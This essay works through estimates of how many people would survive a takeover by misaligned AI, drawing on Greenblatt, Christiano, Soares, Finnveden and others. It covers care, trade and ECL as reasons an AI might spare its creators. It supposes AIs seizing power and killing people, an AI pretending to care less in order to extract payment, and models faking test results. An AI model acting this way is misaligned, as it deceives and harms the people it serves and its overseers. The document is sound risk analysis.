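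In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thought ECL was enough for an AI to care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Nobody in these exchanges showed that an AI would accept ECL, and few people find it convincing. A commenter under Matolcsi's post guessed that something like ECL had a 15% chance of saving humanity, and gave insurance a 30% chance if nothing requiring fewer resources worked. Greenblatt thought kindness was more likely than trade to save people, though he gave insurance perhaps a 35% chance of mattering.

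### When payment and care work together

An AI that cares slightly about its creators would accept a lower price for sparing them. If m is the payment it expects, after allowing for the chance that nobody pays, it spares them when

w + m > c,

assuming that no other preference gets in the way. A payer therefore only has to make up the difference between c and w.

Suppose an AI would have to wait a year to keep its creators alive, and would lose three galaxies by waiting. It values their survival as much as two galaxies, which isn't enough on its own for it to spare them. A distant civilization offers it 15 galaxies to keep them alive, but the AI thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the offer is real, so it values the offer at 1.5 galaxies, which also isn't enough on its own. Together, the AI's care and the offer are worth 3.5 galaxies, so it lets its creators live. Because the AI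 cares, any offer above 10 galaxies is enough to save them, whereas the civilization would otherwise have had to offer more than 30.

Paying an AI to spare its creators makes no difference if it would have spared them anyway, so the effect of payment should be estimated only among AIs that don't care enough to spare them unpaid. Payers would want to pay only those AIs, since they gain nothing by paying the others. An AI that knew this might pretend to care less than it did, and its creators would be in danger if the payers didn't believe it and refused to pay.

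Misaligned AIs, as well as civilizations that kept control of their AIs, might offer other AIs resources to spare their creators. A misaligned AI might do this if it had a little concern for weak agents everywhere, and not only for its own creators. If one AI in fifty devoted a billionth of its resources to this, together they could offer each of the others slightly more than it would lose from a month's delay. This is an exception to Habryka's point, because such AIs could exist even if no species ever aligned an AI.

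It also means that care and payment are likely to fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that slight kindness is common among AIs. If it is common, an AI has an 80% chance of caring enough on its own, and there is also an 80% chance that others would pay enough. If it is rare, both chances are 10%. Each chance averages 45%, so treating them as independent would give a 70% chance that at least one saves the creators. The correct figure is 58%, because if the creators' own AI doesn't care about them, other AIs probably don't either.

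## Putting the parts together: published estimates and a worked example

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research contain the fullest published estimate of how many people would survive an AI takeover. He calls them low-effort and the topic very speculative, and when LessWrong featured them he regretted that nobody had written anything better. They are still useful because he gives a number for nearly every step of the estimate.

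### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt assumes a takeover, but excludes cases where the AIs gained power through deals with humans that the AIs largely kept. He defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He uses "dead" in his usual broad sense, which includes drastic alterations and uploads that people wouldn't want. He doesn't count it as extinction if humans knowingly choose to die out or become something very different.

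He begins with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, whether it comes from care or from payment. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another or never get round to acting on it. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

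0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, which for Greenblatt means more than one part in a thousand. A motive that strong would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. That leaves a chance of about 25% that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

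Greenblatt then adds two other causes of death. The AIs might actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them, and they might kill people to gain or keep power.

| Cause | Chance of killing a large fraction of people | Chance of killing everyone | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 8% | 4% | No figure |
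| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes together | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, or 22% if the causes are independent, and Greenblatt's total is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. When expansion doesn't kill everyone, it kills about 16% of people on average. The takeover kills about 21% when it leaves survivors. Killing from a wish to harm people adds about 3%, assuming 70% of people die in the cases where it kills many but not all. Treating these as independent gives 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 36%.

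When asked how the motive behind the 85% divides, Greenblatt guessed 60% trade and 40% care. In a later comment he put the chance that an AI would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide the same incentive at 75%, if the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If care and trade were independent and those conditions always held, at least one motive would be present 84% of the time. If the conditions held only 70% of the time, the figure would fall to 69%, and Greenblatt agrees that care and trade are correlated, which lowers it further. In the same comment he raised his estimates for industrial expansion, to about 35% that it kills more than half of humanity and about 25% that it causes something effectively like extinction. He said much of the change came from uncertainty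 about what counts as extinction.

### How many people the takeover itself would kill

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would have more reason to kill, because they would find it harder to secure power while billions of people could still resist. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might need human allies for a while.

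He found a comparison with human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of a country's people, moderately persuasive. Several commenters thought the comparison failed because coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI doesn't. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, the commenter said, an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

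Greenblatt answered that an AI can often gain control gradually, and that mass killing along the way would provoke a stronger response. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people rather than 30%. Another commenter feared that an AI would start a nuclear war by hacking or faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

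The commenters are right that an AI wouldn't need subjects, so coups are a poor guide to how much restraint it would show. Greenblatt's point about provoking people applies only while people can still do serious damage. Killing everyone would therefore be most useful to an AI that could already run its own industry but could not yet ignore human resistance. How long an AI would spend in that position depends on how quickly its abilities grow, which nobody knows.

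### Other estimates and what they assume

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths. If "billions" means at least two billion people, or a quarter of humanity, his estimate is compatible with expected deaths of anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5% of humanity, not just 50%.

In the same thread, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction 33% likely. He later revised this to 40% for killing more than half of people and 20% for killing more than 99%, which puts extinction at 20% or less. He gives 25% in his notes, and he suggested 30% in another 2025 discussion. Since one careful forecaster's estimates have varied by more than ten percentage points, small differences between forecasters mean very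 little.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects a takeover to kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. On this view, humans facing boiling oceans would fight desperately, and an AI that overcame them would have little reason to leave survivors who could threaten it. The commenter compares this to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. The comparison is loose, since plagues and wars have often killed a third or half of a population, but none of them was an intelligent opponent trying to kill everyone.

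That commenter's overall estimate is a 29% chance of extinction or of a few humans kept in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The commenter then gives expected deaths of around 89% in the event of a takeover. The arithmetic works if about half of people die in the middle group and if every takeover kills at least 1% of people:

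(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89.

But the 63% could include some takeovers that kill no one. If those made up 13 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given takeover would fall to 66%.

Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's site, put the chance that AIs would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. Among the reasons an AI might spare people, the reader gave about 1% to preferences it gets from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to trade with aliens.

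In their If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies, but don't give a number. They assume that somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, and they predict takeover as well as extinction. Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025) defends their book but gives a lower estimate, 60% that everyone would die and 80% that the results would be unrecoverably catastrophic. If every such catastrophe is a takeover, Raemon's figures imply a 75% chance of extinction given takeover.

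Most polls don't cover how many people would survive an AI takeover, and neither of the two described here did. In *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 12 people gave a median chance of 15% that AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, would lead to mass loss of life. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median chance of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

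| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's notes | 25% extinction, 50% expected deaths | Takeover |
| Christiano | About 50% that billions die | Takeover |
| All-or-nothing commenter | 89% expected deaths | Takeover that kills at least 1% of people |
| Reader on Redwood Research's site | 10–15% that AIs have a motive to spare people | Takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" | Superintelligence built with current methods |
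| Raemon | 60% extinction, 80% unrecoverable catastrophe | Superintelligence built with current methods |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Median 15% for mass loss of life | AGI |
| 59 attendees in 2026 | Median 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Nothing |

### The same calculation with a sceptic's inputs

A small model comes close to Greenblatt's totals and makes it easy to change his inputs. Let s be the chance that the AIs have any motive to spare people, and f the chance that an existing motive isn't enough. Suppose that expansion kills everyone if there is no motive, 70% of people if the motive isn't enough, and 10% if it is. Let a and t be the chances of extinction from a wish to harm people and from the takeover itself, and let h and k be the shares of people who would survive each on average. If the causes are independent,

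chance of extinction = 1 − s(1 − a)(1 − t),

expected deaths = 1 − s(0.9 − 0.6f)hk.

Greenblatt's figures correspond to s = 0.85, f = 0.15, a = 0.04, t = 0.05, h = 0.93 and k = 0.75. These values give 22% for extinction and 52% for expected deaths.

A sceptic might put the chance of any motive to spare people at 15%, the top of the range given by the reader on Redwood Research's site. The other inputs are illustrative. A motive has a 50% chance of not being enough. A wish to harm people causes extinction 10% of the time and kills 17% of people on average. The takeover itself causes extinction 20% of the time and kills half of humanity on average.

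| Inputs | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's | 22% | 52% |
| Greenblatt's, with a 15% chance of a motive | 86% | 92% |
| Greenblatt's, with the sceptic's chance that a motive isn't enough | 22% | 64% |
| Greenblatt's, with the sceptic's figures for a wish to harm | 27% | 57% |
| Greenblatt's, with the sceptic's figures for the takeover itself | 35% | 68% |
| The sceptic's, with an 85% chance of a motive | 39% | 79% |
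| The sceptic's | 89% | 96% |

The chance of a motive affects the result most, mainly because people disagree about it so much. Lowering it by ten points raises the total chance of extinction by about nine points, while raising the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction by ten points raises the total by about eight. But published estimates of the chance of a motive range from about 10% to 85%, and nobody has proposed a range that wide for the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction.

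The table probably understates how much it matters whether a small motive is enough. In the model, an AI whose motive is too weak still leaves some survivors. This matches Greenblatt's figures, but an AI that would give up half a galaxy to spare people, but not a whole one, might let them all die. If an inadequate motive saves nobody, Greenblatt's inputs give a 34% chance of extinction, and raising f to 50% increases it to 61%. So someone who accepts that AIs would probably care a little could still expect extinction if they think caring a little usually isn't enough.

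### Errors that change the answer

Suppose survival requires that an AI comes to care about people, that the care lasts, and that it takes a form people want. If each has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives 12.5%. But all three may depend on how humanlike the AI's mind is. If half of possible AIs have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have 10%, each step still averages 50%, yet the chance of passing all three is about 37%. The second and third probabilities have to be estimates for AIs that passed the earlier steps, which aren't typical of all possible AIs.

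When there are alternative routes to survival, such as care and trade, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower if they are correlated. A commenter suggested that Greenblatt's optimism about each might come from the same belief about how natural niceness is. Greenblatt acknowledged the link and said that if humans on reflection wouldn't want to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both.

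People also count trade as care. The reader who gave AIs a 10–15% chance of caring gave only about 1% to care that isn't a means to something else. Adding a separate chance of trade to the full 10–15% would count trade twice. It is a similar mistake to read Greenblatt's 85% as a belief that AIs will probably be kind, since he put care alone at roughly 35% in one comment and 50% in another.

Estimates that assume a takeover can look much more alarming than overall estimates, even when the forecasters agree. In 2026, one of Greenblatt's colleagues put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with the notes about what would follow. Combined with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction if there is a takeover, that implies about a 9% chance of a takeover in that period that ends in extinction. The 25% in the 2026 survey isn't comparable to Greenblatt's, because it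 doesn't assume a takeover, covers other causes and includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

Whether those futures count as doom depends on the definition. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 people who answered that question did not count disempowerment as doom. The median estimate for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%, so counting it as doom might double a typical respondent's estimate.

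A high chance of survival doesn't make a takeover a good outcome. Greenblatt said he wouldn't call it good if 80% of humans survived a violent takeover that left misaligned AIs in full control. His estimate doesn't measure how free or happy the survivors would be, and nearly all of the wider future would still be lost.

### Whether "everyone will die" is a fair warning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's stated communications objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky make the same case to the public in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people who share much of their alarm think the title is too strong.

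In 2023, a commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care more about their families than about the cosmos. The commenter also argued that if death is not nearly certain, predicting that it is amounts to "deceptive rhetoric" that frightens people into supporting Soares's cause, and compared this to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

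Soares rejected the charge. He thought every plausible future for humanity involved something he would call death. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he expected people to be confined to the Solar System with limited technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also saw no need to mention exotic afterlives, such as aliens restoring the dead, since people who believe in heaven still warn their friends about lethal dangers.

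In 2024 Greenblatt accepted that someone more than 75% confident that a takeover would kill literally everyone could honestly say that it would. A member of Soares's institute set a stricter standard. They said they wouldn't use such confident language if they gave even a 10% chance to a small human population surviving, though they thought the real chance was far lower. Soares is confident enough to use the title honestly under either standard, but Greenblatt isn't.

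The argument resumed under *The title is reasonable*, where Raemon compared the book to an imaginary one from the 1950s called "Nuclear War would kill us all". That book would have been wrong, but its authors wouldn't have been unreasonable if they had argued their case and admitted that civilization might survive in ruins. Raemon also pointed out that "it" in the real book's title means superintelligence built with something like present methods, so people who expect those methods to change a lot first don't necessarily disagree with the title.

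Greenblatt's objections were partly practical. Readers, including employees of AI companies who might otherwise have been sympathetic, may notice one weak argument and dismiss the rest. People who agree with much of the book also have to add a caveat before supporting it. He suggested saying that a takeover seems extremely bad and would kill at least billions of people, while admitting that people disagree about how likely deaths on that scale are.

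Soares replied that he finds survival less likely than Greenblatt does and counts more outcomes as death, such as an AI turning humans into something as different from them as dogs are from wolves. He thought most listeners would be confused and frustrated if he added "except maybe backups of us will be sold to aliens". Greenblatt answered that the definition of death made little difference, because he still expects some people to be alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers.

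Both sides are probably being honest about what they expect. But the public usually hears only the title, which doesn't show that people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether humans would survive. On Greenblatt's figures, a person alive at the time of a takeover would have about an even chance of dying because of it. Soares would think that far too optimistic, but it is frightening enough, and people can warn of it without believing that extinction is certain.

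### What depends on the answer

Christiano considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, so the exact figure makes little difference to how much he cares about AI risk. Greenblatt similarly thinks that expecting 90% of people to die rather than 25%, or putting the chance of extinction at 90% rather than 10%, probably shouldn't change what most people in the field do. He earlier called it "totally insane" to depend on an AI's mercy or on trade, or to think that they make the situation acceptable.

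Among the few people who answered the last question in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the median chance of doom at which developing AGI becomes unacceptable was 1%. If doom means extinction, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. One critic thought it was confused to ask for a threshold at all, because that amounted to asking how many people one was willing to kill. Nearly all the estimates of deaths given takeover are so far above 1% that the dispute over survival could decide whether the risk is below that threshold only if takeover were very unlikely.

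### Fallback values

The answer does matter for planning what to do if developers can't make an AI safe, because they might still be able to influence what sort of misaligned AI they get. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals, Lukas Finnveden asks which properties people would prefer a misaligned AI to have. He thinks every plan of this kind would be significantly worse than building an aligned AI that accepts correction.

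Some of the properties he suggests would help an AI deal peacefully with others as powerful as itself. He would prefer an AI that has no spite (the desire to frustrate others for its own sake) and that values each extra unit of resources less than the last. He also suggests that an AI might cooperate more if it treated its own choices as evidence about what distant agents would do. These properties could also help before a takeover, while humans could still resist and both sides might do better by making a deal.

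Other properties concern humans directly. Finnveden thinks trade with distant civilizations is reasonably likely to secure a small utopia for people, so it might be enough to ensure that the AI doesn't want to harm people and doesn't especially care what happens on Earth in the next few years. If trade failed, it would help if the AI cared somewhat about humans getting what they themselves want. In the worked example, this concern raises s, an absence of spite improves a and h, and diminishing returns could lower f. Finnveden also suggests that AIs that have learned a sense of justice might treat people better if people had taken AI welfare seriously.

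Finnveden doubts that giving an AI these properties is as hard as aligning it, so developers might manage the first even if they fail at the second. A willingness to accept correction may be unnatural for a capable AI, while a lack of spite, or some desire for humans to do well, might be common under certain kinds of training. He proposes testing how training data and methods affect a model's character, for example by comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also play cooperative games.

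Checking the result is difficult because developers can't put a model in a real situation where humans have lost control, and further training may produce only a shallow fix that works on the cases they can test. Finnveden suggests, as a last resort, training several models under different conditions and deploying the one that does best in tests. He calls this a "real hail-mary" because the models might know what the testers wanted and fake it. Training is also risky if it gives an AI strong opinions about people as well as concern for them, because the AI might then want to change people.

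Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives broad safety priority over Claude's own ethics. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic explains that it does this mainly because its efforts to give Claude good values might fail. Safety is then the fallback if Claude's values are bad. A developer could also try Finnveden's approach, in which tolerable values are the fallback if control fails.

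The worked example gives a rough idea of how much fallback values might help. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 35% and the chance that the AIs have a motive to spare people is 75%, with Greenblatt's other inputs unchanged. Raising the chance of a motive to 85% lowers the overall chance of extinction by about three percentage points. Lowering the chance of a takeover to 25% has about the same effect. But the first change reduces expected deaths by about 2% of humanity and the second by nearly 6%, because preventing a takeover also prevents the deaths that a small motive wouldn't.

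## How much of the cosmos would carry the creators' values

Creators who survive a takeover would still have almost no say in what happens to the universe. Even an AI that gave them a billionth of its resources, about 20 galaxies, would use the other 20 billion for its main goals. It could spare them but give them only shelters, or perhaps their own star.

How good the future would be therefore depends mostly on what the AI does with everything else. People who agree that the creators would lose control still disagree about how bad that would be.

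### What the AI would do with the rest

In his 2023 post on cosmopolitan values, Soares separated narrow human desires, such as his own preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate, from broad ones, such as the wish that everyone has ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds get whatever satisfies them. People often tell him that it doesn't matter whether AIs share human values. He suspects they are thinking only of the narrow values and expect a clever AI to have the broad ones anyway. Soares thinks the broad wish is just as human as the taste for vanilla. People can hope that an ant queen gets what she wants, but their goodwill doesn't make her wish them well.

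He also doubts that anyone would be there to enjoy the AI's future. He values an art gallery with a visitor more than an empty one, and he would be thrilled by AIs that could fill the visitor's role, however alien they were, but he expects something bleak. The post mostly states this view rather than arguing for it.

Soares said that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and the economist Robin Hanson wrongly assume that whatever clever AIs decide to do will be good. Christiano replied that Soares didn't understand their position very well, and gave a version that doesn't depend on AIs having cosmopolitan values. In this version, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and it would be better for humans if human wishes prevailed. But humans shouldn't make enormous sacrifices to ensure that, or try to keep AIs as slaves forever, because humans wouldn't want to be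 treated that way if the positions were reversed. Another reason is that people today have gained from ancestors who let values change in ways those ancestors sometimes disliked.

On this view, a universe full of paperclips seems worthless mainly because paperclips are dull. The example is no longer convincing if "paperclip" stands for something strange that selection led an AI to want, much as it led humans to want what they do. Soares called this a fine summary, and said he had written one of the parables in his post to show that such a future could still be worthless. Christiano thought the parable was persuasive mostly because the AI's values sounded silly and simple and because the AI killed everyone along the way.

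They were partly answering different questions. Soares was asking how good the AI's future would be, while the view Christiano described is largely about what humans may fairly do to prevent it. According to Christiano, Sutton agrees that handing the future to human uploads would be better, other things being equal, but objects that the practical alternative to AI successors is an attempt at a slave society. Respect for strange values must also have limits, because, as a comment under *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* points out, someone who embraced every difference in values would have no preferences left.

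Soares's claim that broad sympathy is peculiar to humans is also open to doubt. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, criticizes treating human values as arbitrary facts with no known origin. If those values came from pressures that other minds also face, such as the need to form coalitions against anyone taking over, some AIs might come to share them. An AI that had already taken over would no longer face that pressure, but it might keep values it had formed earlier.

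### Which successors would be good ones

In 2018, Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a future under a good successor has to be worth at least 90% as much as one under an aligned AI.

Christiano argued that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose developers simulated the evolution of life until it produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then gave that civilization control of the real world. If every civilization did this, each would lose its own world and gain someone else's, which seems much better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilizations from taking a new world while keeping their old one, the developers would hand over control only to a civilization that would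 have done the same. Christiano admitted that this was a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. The thought experiment supports his point that a successor can be good without sharing its makers' goals, but the AIs that companies build have a very different origin from an evolved civilization.

He thought that picturing those AIs as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe was as accurate as picturing them as humanity's children. He also warned that developers would soon be able to make AIs that were very good at attracting sympathy, whether or not they deserved it.

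An AI could have a rich inner life and still want to fill the universe with something worthless. Christiano thought an AI's preferences mattered much more than its own experiences, because its preferences would determine what happened to all the other galaxies. Even if an AI wanted many copies of an object that happened to be conscious and happy, he expected little value from them because nobody would be trying to produce happiness.

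*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more hopeful, and argues that people dismiss such futures because they picture a paperclip maximizer or an AI with random preferences. A critic of that post expected most minds in such a future to exist for some reason other than economic production, which would make it matter less whether an AI's workers were conscious. But the critic also said that none of the points they had listed made a clear and strong case that unaligned AIs would be less morally valuable. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, and would grant them some control of the future, as people do with children who don't share their exact values.

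When Christiano forced himself to guess, he said the AI's own projects would recover about 25% of the value lost by building an unaligned AI. He thought more reflection could move this estimate to 0% or above 90%. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because its makers could take their time deciding what they wanted and could later choose to do anything a good successor might have done.

### From one AI to many civilizations

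If the universe contains many civilizations that build AI, the creators' values can be common overall even if most survivors of a takeover have almost nothing. Let q be the fraction of civilizations that misaligned AIs take over, and k the average share of resources that those AIs devote to their creators' values. If all the civilizations are equal in size, and those that keep control use everything according to their own values, the share of the universe that carries some creators' values is

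(1 − q) + qk.

The table gives this share in two parts, first the civilizations that keep control and then what residual care adds.

| Fraction taken over (q) | Share from civilizations that keep control | Added if k is one billionth | Added if k is one thousandth | k that would double the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Half a billionth | 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | About a billionth | 0.1% | 1% |
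| 0.999999 | One millionth | About a billionth | 0.1% | One millionth |

The last column comes from setting qk equal to 1 − q, which gives k = (1 − q) ÷ q. Residual care noticeably changes the total only when k is at least about as large as the fraction of civilizations that keep control. If half of them keep control, AIs that gave their creators a thousandth of everything would barely change the total. If only one in a million keeps control, the same share would make the total about a thousand times larger.

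By the same calculation, a small k adds little compared with preventing takeovers. If every misaligned AI devoted a billionth of its resources to its creators, that would add about as much as lowering q by one billionth.

However, k is an average, so a few generous AIs can raise it more than all the others combined. If one AI in a thousand gives its creators 1% and the rest give a billionth, k is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times what a typical AI gives. Greenblatt's 30% chance of a motive larger than one part in a thousand would imply a k of at least 0.0003, if AIs divided resources in proportion to how much they cared. A k of that size would matter if fewer than about one civilization in 3,000 kept control. But if AIs cared only whether their creators survived, and gave them a single star, k would be about 10⁻²⁰, too small to make a noticeable difference at any of these values of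 q.

Nobody has data on q. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, doesn't expect civilizations run by misaligned AI to be significantly more numerous than those whose values come from evolved species, which suggests that q is not far above 0.5. But if Soares is right that a civilization's failure may already be almost certain in every branch of reality, q could be very close to 1. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.999999 should expect about 25% of the universe to carry creators' values, with nearly all of that coming from the first possibility. So k matters most when q is close to 1, which is also when the least of the universe would carry creators' values.

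### When civilizations compete for space

Civilizations may differ in size. If those run by misaligned AI were twice as large on average, a q of 0.5 would mean that a third of the universe carried the creators' values, rather than half. A slightly earlier start wouldn't cause such a difference. If two civilizations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, a century's head start moves the border between them by about 50 light years, and Matolcsi estimates that they start at least 100 million light years apart. Faster probes or success in war would matter much more.

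A misaligned AI can also take space from species that kept control of their own AIs. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden recalls his old estimate that only about a third of the space humanity could reach before any aliens would never be reached by aliens at all. If nobody expanded from Earth, aliens would eventually settle the other two thirds. With a q of 0.5, about a third of humanity's potential territory would then carry the values of some other species. A misaligned AI from Earth would keep that territory for its own goals. By this measure, it would be worse than nobody ever expanding from Earth, unless its own goals were worth something. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay made the same argument more strongly, calling an expansionist AI with no moral value much worse than a nuclear war that wiped out humanity.

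How much humans would value that territory depends on how closely other species' values match theirs. Finnveden gave a one-third chance that his considered values would turn out to be fairly simple, perhaps some form of the view that pleasure is what matters. In that case, he guessed that a third of evolved civilizations with far-reaching values would want the same thing. Otherwise he would value a benefit to their goals about 10% as much as a benefit to his own. The average overlap is then

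⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 18%.

So if aliens controlled a third of the territory, that third would be worth about 6% of the whole to someone with Finnveden's values. Finnveden called his numbers terrible, but they show that "creators' values" covers many different values, and that people might not care much for most of them.

The value of an AI's own projects can easily outweigh both k and the differences between species. Let u be what those projects are worth for each unit of resources, by the creators' standards, compared with 1 when the creators use the resources themselves. The total value is

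(1 − q) + qk + q(1 − k)u.

If q is 0.99 and u is 25%, the Christiano guess, the total is about 26%, and all but one percentage point of that comes from the AIs' own projects. But u can be negative. Another commenter on the 2018 essay feared that an indifferent AI would build huge numbers of workers that could suffer, if pain were the most efficient way to guide them. If u were −1%, the harm would cancel 99% of the value created by the civilizations that had kept control.

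### Care for one's makers and care for the weak

So far we have assumed that each AI cares only about its own creators. If a million AIs each devoted a billionth of their resources to their makers, they would support a million different species, and none of the AIs would have any reason to value what the others did. But an AI that cared about weak agents in general would want its own makers to survive, along with the makers of every other AI and any young civilization it met as it expanded.

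Christiano's inference from human kindness concerns this general kind of care, since people help animals that had no part in creating humans. Training could produce either kind. An AI that learned specifically to serve humans might still care somewhat about them but not about other species. If it instead learned a broader idea of kindness from human writing, it might apply that idea to anyone.

If an AI cares enough to spare its creators on its own, they survive under either kind of concern. The kind matters when the AI cares too little for that. Many AIs can share a concern for weak agents everywhere, so they can gain by all acting on it, even if none of them would do so alone.

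The mechanism would be evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) introduces it with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who can't communicate each choose either to give, which adds $2 to every other player's winnings, or to take, which adds $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking.

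But if the players think alike, a player who gives has reason to expect more of the others to give. Giving is worthwhile if it makes each of the others about 13 percentage points more likely to give, because 13% of $38 is about $5. With 2,000 players, an increase of an eighth of a percentage point would be enough. Agents across a very large universe resemble players in an enormous version of this game, so even weak correlations might matter.

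An AI's decision whether to spare its makers has the same structure. Suppose the survival of any species of makers is worth w to it, and sparing its own loses it c. If it cares only about its own makers, it spares them when w is greater than c, and the choices of other AIs make no difference. Now suppose it cares about weak agents everywhere, and its choice to spare them is evidence that M other AIs will do the same. It then spares its makers when

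(1 + M)w > c.

If an AI gives its creators' survival a weight of one trillionth, that is too little to justify a month's delay, which loses about 17 trillionths. But if 16 other AIs would make the same choice, the AI expects sparing its creators to mean that 17 species survive, which is just enough to justify the delay. The expected number is the same if 16,000 other AIs each become a tenth of a percentage point more likely to spare their makers.

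Oesterheld argues that agents who cooperate in this way need to know roughly what their partners want and be able to provide it. An AI that wanted to help a distant AI build gold obelisks, for example, would first have to guess that anyone wanted them. Helping weak agents avoids some of this difficulty, because an AI can start with its own makers, whom it can observe and already controls.

Oesterheld explains that an agent can sensibly help a weaker one that will never be able to return the help, since its choice is evidence that others in a similar position will be generous too. But helping someone who doesn't reason this way brings no such benefit by itself, and most humans don't. An AI following evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would therefore have a reason to spare humans only if the AI or its partners cared what happened to them. Other misaligned AIs could be those partners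 if slight care for the weak were common among them.

Caring about weak agents in general can lead AIs to give less if they don't cooperate. Suppose each AI cares about the total resources that go to weak agents everywhere, with each doubling of that total worth as much as the last. An AI that gave this a weight of one billionth would give away a billionth of its resources if it were alone. If a billion such AIs each assumed that the others would give anyway, each would give only about a billionth of that amount, or the output of roughly a hundred Suns rather than 20 galaxies. Cooperation would restore the full amount. An AI couldn't rely on others to save its own makers, though, because no distant AI could reach them in time.

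### Would AIs cooperate with strangers?

The most damaging objection is that an agent's choices may be evidence mainly about agents who share its values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds this plausible and thinks it probably makes ECL a poor guide for advanced superintelligences as well as for humans and early AIs.

Jim Buhler made a similar argument in 2023 in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. Buhler argued that two agents' choices are linked only if both accept the theory behind ECL, process evidence in similar ways and encounter compatible evidence. A person after lunch is much more likely to make the same choice as their self before lunch, who also shares their values, than as a random alien who accepts ECL. Even a different mood might break the link. Buhler later considered DiGiovanni's version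 of the argument better.

The effect on an AI's decision is easy to calculate. When another AI with the same main goal spares its makers, that goal loses c again. If a fraction s of the M other AIs share its main goal, it spares its makers when

(1 + M)w > (1 + sM)c.

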